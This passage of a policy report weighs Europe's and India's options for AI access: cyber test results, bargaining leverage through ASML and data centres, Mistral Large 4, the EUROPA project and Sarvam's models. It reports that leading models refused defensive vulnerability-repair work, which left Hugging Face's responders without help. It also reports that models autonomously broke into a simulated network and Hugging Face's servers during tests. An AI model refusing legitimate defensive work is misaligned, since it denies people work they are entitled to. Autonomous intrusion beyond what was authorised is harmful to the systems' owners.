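Indian languages fall in between. General models are improving at Tamil and Marathi as their developers find more text and speech to train on, and hundreds of millions of Indians already use these models. Indian developers may keep their lead longest where recordings are scarce, as with rural dialects or callers who switch between two languages on a bad phone line. A government that wants to support specialised AI should probably pay for recordings and good tests first, and expect to replace the models every year or two.

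### Whether last year's model is good enough

Cyber security is the hardest test of Caudron's claim that the previous model will do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, when three OpenAI models attacked the network without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

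OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in June, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the leading company's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in about five months. A follower six or seven months behind, as the best open-weight models were this autumn, could still fail every time at a task the leaders had mastered.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. OpenAI's safeguards were also turned off, so ordinary customers could not expect the same help from the model.

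Other tests found a smaller gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The older model succeeded roughly half as often on medium challenges (15 per cent against 30) and hard ones (17 against 39), though the gap was wider on easy ones (14 against 63). Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

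The gap can be much wider on a long attack because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the attack 3 per cent of the time (0.9³²). At 99 per cent per step, it will complete the attack 72 per cent of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, which narrows the gap, but the AI Security Institute saw something similar in April on an easier network that did take 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts, while the next-best model averaged 16 and finished none.

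Most business use of AI is less demanding than hacking. When a clerk checks each translated letter or summarised invoice, errors don't accumulate, so a model that is right 90 per cent of the time may save nearly as much work as one that is right 99 per cent of the time. Hacking is also easy to practise and score, because a hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to score and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. A new generation of models may therefore improve less at advising clients than at breaking into networks.

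The previous model is likely to be enough for work with a fixed standard and a person checking it. A good translation, for example, stays good when someone else gets a better translator. The previous model is riskier for work that AI does alone over many steps, such as large software projects, and for any contest with a rival who has the newest model. A network that was safe against last year's attackers, for instance, may not be safe against this year's.

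Even organisations that use AI only for routine work have networks to defend. The best open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by six to ten months in tests that AI Security Institute staff ran in 2025, and by less in 2026. If the lag stays that short, criminals may be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra by the middle of 2027. European and Indian defenders would need access to the best models before then to find and repair weaknesses first.

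India may be moving in the opposite direction. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the government may ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. That would protect secrets and guard against losing access, but some of the organisations most likely to be attacked with the best models would be using weaker ones. The government still wants stronger Indian models, and ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that by July it had chosen 20 proposals for support, 12 of them for large language models.

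### Who keeps the profit

If European and Indian products run on foreign models, part of what customers pay goes abroad. Martens made a rough estimate of how much. He assumed that AI would raise productivity by 3 per cent in the nine-tenths of the economy outside the digital industry, and that digital firms would capture half of the gain. In the EU's €18 trillion economy, the total gain would be about €490 billion a year. If all the digital firms were American, Europeans would keep about €245 billion and pay the rest to the United States. That is a large sum, but Europe would still be much better off than if it had not adopted AI. The result depends heavily on the assumption of an even split, for which Martens gives no evidence.

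So far, Indian consumers pay foreign AI companies very little. Dhruvaraj reports that they spent about 1.13 billion rupees on ChatGPT between April and June 2026. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May, so spending averaged about 3.4 rupees per user for the quarter, or roughly three US cents. Spending on Claude was 622 million rupees, nearly 19 times as much as a year earlier. Indian suppliers earn even less. Sarvam's revenue for the financial year to March 2026 was 451 million rupees, about a quarter of what consumers spent on ChatGPT and Claude in those three months.

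These figures cover only consumers, not businesses that pay foreign suppliers for the models in their products. How much profit such a business keeps depends on how easily it can switch models. If several models pass the machine-tool maker's tests, including one it can download, no supplier can charge much more than the cost of running its model. If only one model passes, its owner can raise the price enough to take most of the profit, or sell a competing fault-finding assistant to the same customers. European and Indian companies are therefore likely to keep the smallest share of the profit on long, unsupervised tasks, where the newest models are furthest ahead.

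## The view that bargaining power can secure access

A country without its own frontier models might still secure access to American ones if it controls something that American AI companies or the US government need. A successful bargain would cost less than building a rival to OpenAI, and it would give European and Indian users the best models rather than ones half a year behind. But the bargain would have to hold in a crisis, so its value depends on what each side could do to the other and how fast.

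### Indispensable rather than self-sufficient

The best-known version of the argument is *Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario by Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues published the day before the US order of 12 June. They think Europe is unlikely to compete in language models, and they expect the US and China to ban open models. Europe would then have to rely on closed American models, and they want it to secure access by making itself indispensable.

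In the story, Europe wastes its chances to bargain. In 2028 the US government presses the Netherlands to stop ASML selling its older lithography machines to China. Other member states offer little support, and the Dutch give in without getting anything in return. A year later computing power runs short and the US rations inference by country. American cloud companies halve most European countries' allocations, and a proposal for trade retaliation fails to win a qualified majority. By 2031 Europe's only remaining asset is ASML, and the White House moves to take control of it.

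Juijn and colleagues want Europe to start building leverage now. They propose working with American partners to build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity in Europe, on terms that keep the data centres under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI. A small coalition of middle powers would bargain together, using its members' positions in the supply chain as leverage. Europe would also build up its robotics and industrial AI, and screen foreign investment in its manufacturers. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of what will happen. But the rationing it imagines in 2029 is a useful test of the proposals, because Europe would most need guaranteed access during a shortage.

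### The Transformative AI Strategy

In September a group of economists, former politicians and computer scientists published a more detailed plan, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group's senior members, including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the Oxford computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska. The plan covers both a European frontier project and guaranteed access to foreign models, but it concentrates on access because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

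The plan has more than 40 recommendations. According to trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), they include:

- an alliance of member states to secure supply chains
- bringing leading AI expertise and technology into the EU's institutions
- making AI data centres easier to build
- protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats
- making Europe the world leader in testing and security technology.

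Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that the alliance would also use Europe's chokepoints, above all ASML. The group wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing to triple to 15 per cent by 2030. Schnitzer expects this to require around €1.3 trillion, some of it from foreign investors.

Philip Fox and Michiel Bakker, who co-wrote the scenario, also contributed to *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, so the plan is not independent support for the scenario. Not every contributor endorses all of the plan. The group also left out how to support AI adoption, although adoption largely determines what access is worth.

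Experts disagree about how much leverage Europe has. The Commission's forum considered it substantial, while Negele and colleagues call it limited. According to the European Commission, the forum asked for a clear assessment of Europe's leverage at every level of AI production. CFG wants a full map of dependencies in the semiconductor industry. European governments apparently do not yet know what they could credibly threaten or offer.

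### How ASML's machines would work as a threat

ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet machines to chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel, not to OpenAI or Nvidia. Some of these chipmakers make the processors and memory that American AI companies buy. The machines need Dutch export licences, so the Netherlands could refuse or delay deliveries until the US restored access to a model.

This threat would be hard to aim at the United States. A ban on deliveries to American factories would hurt Intel and TSMC's plants in Arizona, but AI chips would keep arriving from Taiwan. A ban on deliveries to Taiwan would do more harm to American AI companies, but it would also harm Europe's own chip supply and a Taiwanese government that had done nothing wrong.

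The threat would also work slowly, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. Suppose their stock of machines and their chip output would otherwise both grow 20 per cent a year. After a year without deliveries, output would be 17 per cent lower than it would have been, and after two years 31 per cent lower. Chipmakers would probably cut production of phone processors before that of AI chips, which earn them more. American AI developers might notice little for a year, whereas a European hospital could lose access to an online model in a day.

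ASML could do harm much sooner by withdrawing its engineers and spare parts, since the machines need constant maintenance. But this would hurt South Korean and Taiwanese customers as much as American ones and give all of them a reason to fund a competitor.

The United States could retaliate against ASML directly. The company's subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes the extreme-ultraviolet light source for its machines, and another ASML plant, in Connecticut, makes other modules. If the US government blocked exports of these parts, ASML could not complete new machines. The Commerce Department could also use the foreign direct product rule, which gives it jurisdiction over some foreign goods made with American technology. Both steps would eventually leave American companies short of chips too, so neither side could use its power without harming itself.

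Retaliation could also spread beyond chips. ASML's sales in 2025 were about €33 billion, while the EU exports more than €500 billion of goods to the United States each year. An extra tariff of 10 percentage points would add over €50 billion a year in duties if trade volumes stayed the same, although American buyers would pay part of that. Europe also relies on American weapons and intelligence.

American officials would have to believe that the Dutch might really act. A threat deters them if

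q × L > G

Here L is what the US would lose if Europe carried out the threat, q is the probability that American officials assign to Europe doing so, and G is what the US would gain by withholding access. If L were $200 billion and q only 5 per cent, the threat would deter them only when withholding access was worth less than $10 billion. Support from other European governments would raise q. A shortage of computing would raise G, because any chip serving a European hospital could serve an American customer instead. The threat is therefore weakest in the shortage that Juijn and colleagues describe.

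ASML may be more useful for making offers than threats. The US government wants the Netherlands to limit what ASML sells to China, and in 2023, under American pressure, the Dutch agreed to restrict sales of some older types of machine. Europe could make further cooperation depend on access to frontier models. It would lose some sales to China but would not have to start a trade war with its main ally.

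Two of the obstacles that CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) identifies would make such a deal difficult. The EU has no common position on China, and European leaders fear that a US-China deal could change any part of US policy. A Dutch government that had given up sales to China to please the US might then see American companies resume theirs.

### Customers, engineers and building sites

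The EU could threaten to restrict American companies' access to its market. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument allows it to limit imports, services, investment and public contracts when another country tries to force a policy on it. The Commission can take about four months to investigate. Then at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must agree that coercion has taken place. This process would be too slow to help a company that lost access to its AI model overnight.

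Shutting out American AI would also deprive Europeans of the access they were trying to protect. Excluding one supplier from government contracts would do less damage at home. But losing European customers would hurt AI companies least during a chip shortage, when they can sell the same capacity elsewhere.

The US can bargain with access too. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?*, a paper from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, predicts that the US will sell complete AI infrastructure packages through individual negotiations and ask for regulatory concessions in return. That would tempt member states to make their own deals. If Poland or Ireland could get better access by opposing a European AI rule, the EU would have less to bargain with on behalf of the other member states.

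India can act faster. In June 2020 it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps almost overnight, although TikTok had around 200 million Indian users. A similar ban on ChatGPT would affect more people, but OpenAI would lose little income at first because Indian consumers pay so little for it. OpenAI would mainly lose future growth and what it learns from Indian users, and those users would be angry with their own government.

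Engineers are even harder to use as a threat, because India could not stop them working for American companies without hurting the engineers first. Their skills help India more by attracting companies, since those that employ many people there have a reason to lobby for good relations.

A country with land and electricity has the most to offer before construction begins, when companies are comparing sites. Once a data centre is built, its owner cannot move it, and the host could tax it or stop the chips from leaving, so companies ask for protection in advance. Even a large share of the world's data centres might give Europe less power than it seems to. Suppose American companies kept 15 per cent of the world's AI computing in Europe and suddenly lost all of it. If the world total were tripling every year, growth elsewhere would replace the loss in about two months. A sudden outage would still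 badly disrupt their customers, but it would not cripple the American AI industry.

### What governments have promised so far

The EU has already tried a mild form of this bargain. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt matching security rules. In return, the US said it would "endeavor to facilitate" such exports once the rules were in place. The statement did not guarantee access to models, so it gave European users no protection against the June order.

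India's agreements are similar. In February 2025 Donald Trump and Narendra Modi launched a technology partnership called TRUST and promised a plan for building AI infrastructure in India with American technology. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, and it and the US announced a trade framework under which they expect to exchange more AI processors and other data-centre equipment. None of these agreements commits the US to supplying new frontier models, and neither does the assurance that Krishnan reported after the June order.

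The EU and India have cooperated on semiconductors since 2023 under a memorandum that covers research, skills and supply chains. They concluded free-trade negotiations in January 2026. A month later, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, the EU opened an office to help Indian technology workers move to Europe legally. These measures may help both sides build chips and hire engineers, but neither side has a frontier model to offer the other.

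The United Arab Emirates has got more from bargaining. In May 2025 it agreed with the US to host a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi and to invest in American data centres. That November, the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the Emirati company G42. The deal shows that a country with money and electricity can bargain for chips. But the exports still needed US approval, and the Emirates had to accept American security conditions.

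Governments have also broken firmer promises when supplies ran short. In spring 2021, as Covid-19 cases surged at home, India held back vaccine exports, including doses that an Indian manufacturer had contracted to supply to poorer countries. Indian officials had a duty to their own citizens, and American officials would cite the same duty if they rationed AI during a shortage.

### Who would join a coalition

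Juijn and colleagues want the Netherlands, Germany and France to form a small group with countries such as Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. They do not mention India, which CFG includes among Europe's potential partners. Each country has something to offer, but the US could put pressure on each of them.

| Possible member | What it brings | Where the US could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
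| Netherlands | ASML | ASML's American plants |
| Germany | Zeiss optics, industrial data | Exports of cars and machinery |
| France | Mistral, nuclear power | American chips and cloud services |
| UK | AI Security Institute, researchers | Nuclear and intelligence cooperation |
| Japan | Chipmaking materials and equipment | Military protection |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Military protection |
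| Canada | Researchers, electricity | Trade, since most of its exports go to the US |
| Norway | Hydropower, a huge state investment fund | The fund's American holdings |
| India | Users, engineers | Exports of IT services |

If each of the first eight members had a 90 per cent chance of standing firm under pressure, there would be only a 43 per cent chance that all eight would do so (0.9⁸). But the coalition wouldn't always need all of them. The Netherlands alone could hold up shipments of ASML's machines, and South Korea could disrupt most of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory. The other members could help by sharing the cost of retaliation, for example by compensating Dutch exporters. If they only issued statements of support, the Netherlands would be as exposed as it is in the scenario.

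So far these countries have found it easier to agree on safety. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Signing that appeal required little sacrifice from them, whereas a threat to withhold memory chips would put South Korea's biggest companies and its alliance with the US at risk.

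The US is also organising its allies. Japan, South Korea, the UK and India all belong to Pax Silica, so they would be bargaining against the leader of a group they joined to secure their supplies. But Europeans may not simply follow the American lead. Trump's plan to upgrade a US-led AI alliance met European resistance in November, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

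India would probably join some of the coalition's work and avoid the rest. It prefers to deal with each great power separately, as it did after the June order. Joint purchases of chips, shared tests and common terms for data centres would suit this approach. India would have little reason to risk its IT exports over a European dispute, unless the Europeans offered something in return, such as firm access to their models and equipment.

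Some critics think the scenario makes middle powers look weaker than they are because it treats AI as a race. A race ranks everyone on one scale, so a large market, skilled workers and strong industries matter only if they help a country build better models. In the scenario, ASML, which both rivals need, becomes a reason for the US to threaten Europe. In a less decisive contest, Europe could sell to both sides and buy from several suppliers, as India tries to do. This argument seems right for ordinary business but is less reassuring for cyber defence, where a lag of a few months matters more.

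### Whether hosting American data centres deepens dependence

The technology policy researcher Frederike Kaltheuner accepts that Europe must act urgently but thinks hosting would make its position worse. Chips are scarce, so Europe would have to outbid places with cheaper power and easier planning rules, probably through tax breaks, looser environmental standards and guaranteed electricity. It would also be competing with its own coalition partners for those chips. Much of the new capacity would then run American models on American cloud platforms. She adds that the scenario's remedy would not prevent the rationing it describes in 2029, because that rationing is a routine decision made under scarcity, which no contract can rule out.

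*Europe 2031* argues that Europe can't build on this scale alone, so it should accept American partners and insist on European jurisdiction and guaranteed access. Jurisdiction would let a government stop an operator from removing its chips, or require it to rent some of them to European companies. But it would not have kept Anthropic's models available in June.

A stronger contract would store a copy of the model's weights in Europe and let a European operator keep running them if the supplier withdrew. Europe would then lose access only to new versions. But an American laboratory would worry about theft, and the US government might demand an export licence for the weights. If both refused, Europe would learn that the guarantee of access was weak before it had paid for the data centres.

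Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who helped lead the work on the September strategy, has proposed a different bargain. European manufacturers would contribute industrial data and expertise, American laboratories would contribute models, and the two would become so closely integrated that neither could easily exploit the other. This summary comes from a critique of the proposal, Caffarra (2026), *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. Leicht now concedes that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy" in itself. Caffarra, a competition economist, argues that whoever controls the model and the computing will end up with most of the profit, as American companies did in cloud services.

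An example shows where they disagree. Suppose a fault-finding product that combines a machine-tool maker's data with a laboratory's frontier model earns €10 million a year. Without a deal, the maker could earn €4 million using an open-weight model, and the laboratory could earn €1 million by using its staff and chips elsewhere. The deal adds €5 million to what they could earn apart. If they split that gain evenly, the maker gets €6.5 million and the laboratory €3.5 million.

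A few years later, the manufacturer has rebuilt its repair service around the model and would earn only €1 million without it. Splitting the gain evenly now gives each side €5 million. If the laboratory has also learned enough from the data to earn €3 million with a rival manufacturer, the first manufacturer's share falls to €4 million, no more than it could have earned with the open-weight model at the start.

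Leicht's bargain works only if the laboratory comes to depend on the manufacturer as much as the manufacturer depends on it. A manufacturer can improve its chances by keeping its data on its own machines, forbidding the laboratory to train on that data and regularly testing a replacement model. Kaltheuner recommends a similar approach for governments, which could use public contracts to require that customers can switch suppliers and to create business for European cloud companies. These measures would also help anyone negotiating a guarantee from the US, because having an alternative would make it easier to refuse a bad offer.

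The value of a guarantee depends on how the AI market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures. In one, capable models become cheap to train and many companies catch up, so models never become a chokepoint and Europe would have given something up for access it could get anyway. In another, models are interchangeable but so expensive that only giant companies can supply them. Europe could then make suppliers compete on price, but a US order covering all the American ones would still leave it without enough supply. In a third, the frontier splits into many specialised niches, some of which Europeans might lead.

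In the last scenario, each generation needs more computing, data and money than the one before, and a few companies pull ahead. Guaranteed access would help Europe and India most in that scenario, but the US would also gain most from withholding it.

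## What European and Indian developers have built so far

How much Europe or India should offer for guaranteed access to American models depends on what they could use instead. Europe's best model is Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026. It programs about as well as good Chinese open-weight models but is far behind the leading American models overall. The EU is giving another group computing time to train a second large model. Indian developers have built much smaller models, mostly for speech and Indian languages.

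### Mistral Large 4

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published its weights on 29 October. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. Many of its layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and route each token through only a few of them. According to Maier, Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four for each token, plus one that is always on. About 49 billion parameters are therefore active for each token. The active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic the model needs, while the total determines how much memory it takes up. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a compressed version fits on four of Nvidia's B200 chips.

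Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index two days before Mistral released the weights. The index combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge, and most of it now uses questions or answers that developers cannot see. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the scores for Mistral's models.

| Model | Developer | Weights in late October 2026 | Score |
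|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | promised | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | open | 32 |
| Large 4 | Mistral, France | open | 26 |
| Medium 3.5 | Mistral, France | open | 5 |

Mistral's Large 4 is much better than Medium 3.5. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, calls the preview the best model from outside the United States and China. It scored 38 on the previous version of the index and 25 on the new one, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

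Price does not make up for the gap. Large 4 cost $2.06 per task on the index, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, and even Opus 5.5 on its lowest effort setting scored 35 at $0.98. A customer who only wants good answers cheaply has little reason to rent Large 4. But Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that the top request from banks, manufacturers and other regulated companies is "business continuity", because they worry about losing access to closed models.

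### Where Large 4 is strong

Large 4 does best at programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, Mistral reports a score of 41 per cent, compared with 40 for GLM-5.3 and 31 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The preview scored 28. Mistral attributes the rise to three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which also made the model faster.

Large 4's other abilities seem to have improved little in those three weeks. Terminal-Bench makes up a tenth of the Intelligence Index, so a 13-point gain there should add about 1.3 points to the index. Large 4's index score rose by one point between the preview and the release.

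Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. At first, it did lead the models with published weights on Terminal-Bench, but Artificial Analysis had already measured Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available, at 67 per cent, higher than any American model it tested. By 16 November Sarvam was hosting K3.1 Pro, so its weights had evidently become available and Mistral's lead had lasted less than three weeks. Mistral also claims a lead on FrontierCode 2.0, which checks whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, but that lead depends on how the test is run. Mistral reports 19.7 per cent for Large 4 and 19.3 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis got 28 per cent for DeepSeek, using its own agent software and a recent version of DeepSeek's model.

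Stock also described Large 4 as the best open-weight model for cyber security. Mistral's own chart of an independent cyber index places Large 4 third among open models with 51 per cent, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57 per cent) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56 per cent), from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The released version did better on the part of the index that requires a model to find, reproduce and repair real flaws in open-source software, scoring 79 per cent, level with MiMo. According to Mistral, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a task of this kind because they refuse to do it.

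Such refusals can be a problem for defenders. In July, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. Large 4 now gives European defenders an option built in Europe for such emergencies, though Z.ai's model was good enough in July.

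### How much computing went into it

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips over roughly two months. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. If the chips ran at 15 to 35 per cent of that speed, the training run used between 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total could be up to twice as high if Mistral used faster, less precise arithmetic.

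Epoch AI estimates that the first Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Mistral's largest training run may therefore have hardly grown in more than two and a half years. At fivefold growth a year, the leaders' training compute would have grown about seventyfold in that time. Most of Mistral's progress must have come from better data and methods, many of which other developers worked out first, and this supports the fast-follower view.

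### Mistral as a landlord

Mistral increasingly sells computing infrastructure as well as models. In August it opened its platform to other developers' models, starting with GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, according to ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026). Customers can choose whether their requests run in Europe or the United States, although Mistral does not rule out sending limited data to subcontractors elsewhere.

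Mistral also sells "European Compute Units", long-term commitments through which customers help pay for new data centres in return for access to them. According to ServerNews, Mistral has under 200 megawatts of capacity, hopes to reach 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, and is targeting up to a gigawatt by 2030. A gigawatt is roughly the size of the largest single AI data centres today.

Mistral announced a €3 billion funding round in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which presents this combination of open models, computing and finished products as the company's main advantage. More than 125 large companies, including Airbus and ASML, use Mistral's services. Customers can train their own versions of its models with the software Mistral used for Large 4.

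The combination makes commercial sense because hosting earns money whichever model a customer prefers. It also helps explain why Mistral changed its licensing. Artificial Analysis lists the previous flagship, Large 3, under an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets any cloud company sell access to the model, but cloud companies need Mistral's permission to do the same with Large 4.

Stock questioned whether businesses can trust Chinese models, although his company, Mistral, rents one out. He told Nolan that someone could adjust a model to leak a company's secrets. A customer can reduce that risk by running the model on machines that cannot send data outside, but this is harder for agents that need the internet to do their work.

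### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission wants a second European developer of large models. On 13 February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge with EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. Under the rules in the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), one winner would receive up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. The winner would have to train a model with a "computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters" and make it openly available. The Commission encouraged applicants to use a mixture of experts. Applications closed on 13 April.

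On 19 June, a week after the US order against Anthropic's models, the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, an Italian company that specialises in AI for banks and other regulated businesses. According to *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the consortium's model will be open-source, work in all 24 official EU languages and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". EUROPA had not released a model by early December 2026, but the computing award lasts a year, so the lack of a release is not a sign of failure.

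The award seems too small for the Commission's ambition. EuroHPC JU (2026) lists 12 supercomputers but gives no total for their AI computing power, so any estimate is rough. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each comparable to an H100. If all 12 machines together equal 40,000 H100s, the winner's 2.5 per cent share is 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 8.8 million chip-hours over the year. At 15 to 35 per cent utilisation, this is enough for 0.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

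| Computing available | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| EUROPA's whole award, lower estimate | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| EUROPA's whole award, upper estimate | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Half the award, with the rest spent on experiments | 0.2 × 10²⁵ to 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (speculative) | about 6 × 10²⁵ |

In a year, EUROPA could therefore do about as much training as Mistral did in two months. Renting the same amount of computing would cost $13 million to $26 million at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, while the Chinese follower MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year. EUROPA would get more computing if EuroHPC's new machines counted towards its share, and Domyn and its partners may have chips of their own. But EUROPA would need many times the award to match GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

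### What 400 billion parameters would and wouldn't show

The Commission described 400 billion parameters as a scale associated with the world's most advanced AI systems. Meta passed it in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters that is no longer considered a frontier model. Large 4 has more than twice the required number, and Mistral says the model was trained on data that included every official EU language.

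Parameter count is also a poor guide to a model's ability. Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench rose 13 points between the preview and the release, while its parameter count stayed the same. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Large 4, but scored only 21 per cent on the same test in Mistral's comparison.

The requirement also doesn't fix how much training a model gets. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token counts only active parameters in a mixture of experts. If EUROPA spent 10²⁵ FLOP on a model that used all 400 billion parameters for every token, it could train on only about 4 trillion tokens. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its similar model, enough for nearly 16 trillion. With 40 billion active parameters, EUROPA could train on about 42 trillion tokens with the same compute, so it has good reason to follow the Commission's advice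 and build a mixture of experts. But a team can raise the total number of parameters in such a model by adding more experts, each of which then processes a smaller share of the tokens.

A better competition would have set a target score on tests hidden from applicants and offered more computing power to a team that reached it. EUROPA's model could still be useful if it is more open than Mistral's or better at smaller languages such as Maltese and Estonian. The project will also train people to build large models, and Europe needs those people however well the model scores.

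### India's models trained from scratch

Sarvam began by adapting foreign models. It built OpenHathi, its 2023 Hindi model, on Meta's Llama 2, and Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, on a small Mistral model. In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, it presented two mixture-of-experts models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger one, Sarvam 105B, has about 10 billion active parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the middle estimate for Large 4.

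In July Sarvam cut the price of its 105B model to $0.80 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. Sarvam says this is about five and a half times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. Mistral's Large 4 costs only about a third more to use than Sarvam 105B, though it has ten times as many parameters. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, which averages $1.05 for a customer who sends three tokens for each one received.

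There is little independent evidence of Sarvam 105B's quality, particularly in Indian languages. None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index is designed for those languages, so the index cannot show whether Sarvam's model handles Marathi better than GPT-6 Astra does. A fair comparison would need exams, conversations and documents written in each language by native speakers, and testers with no stake in the result. Until someone runs such a comparison regularly, the best evidence of Sarvam's strength is the heavy use of its voice services.

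Madgula (2026) notes in *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* that two other developers also attracted attention at the summit. BharatGen, a publicly funded group of universities led by IIT Bombay, presented Param2, a language model with 17 billion parameters. Gnani.ai, a company that automates telephone calls, presented speech models. Like Sarvam, both had proposals among the 20 that the government had chosen to support by the summer of 2026. There is much less public information about what the other teams have finished.

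Several Indian models are widely used, though the government did not select them and they get little attention abroad. One is Hanooman, a family of models built by a partnership that includes the conglomerate Reliance and nine of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). Madgula reports that it powers the assistant of the state railway's ticketing company and handles millions of queries a day in Hindi and other languages. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, has built a system that translates between all 22 of India's officially recognised languages, which Madgula says no other open-source system can do. The group also publishes text collections that other Indian laboratories use to train their models. These collections may do more for Indian AI than any single model, because developers can reuse them for each new model.

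### Sarvam's plan for a trillion parameters

Sarvam now wants to compete more directly with the leading AI companies. At its developer conference in July 2026, its co-founder Pratyush Kumar announced a forthcoming model of more than a trillion parameters, trained from scratch in India for programming, cyber security, simulation and scientific research. He expected it within six months, by the end of January 2027. Sarvam also opened an office in San Francisco and hired Devendra Singh Chaplot, formerly of Mistral, as an adviser.

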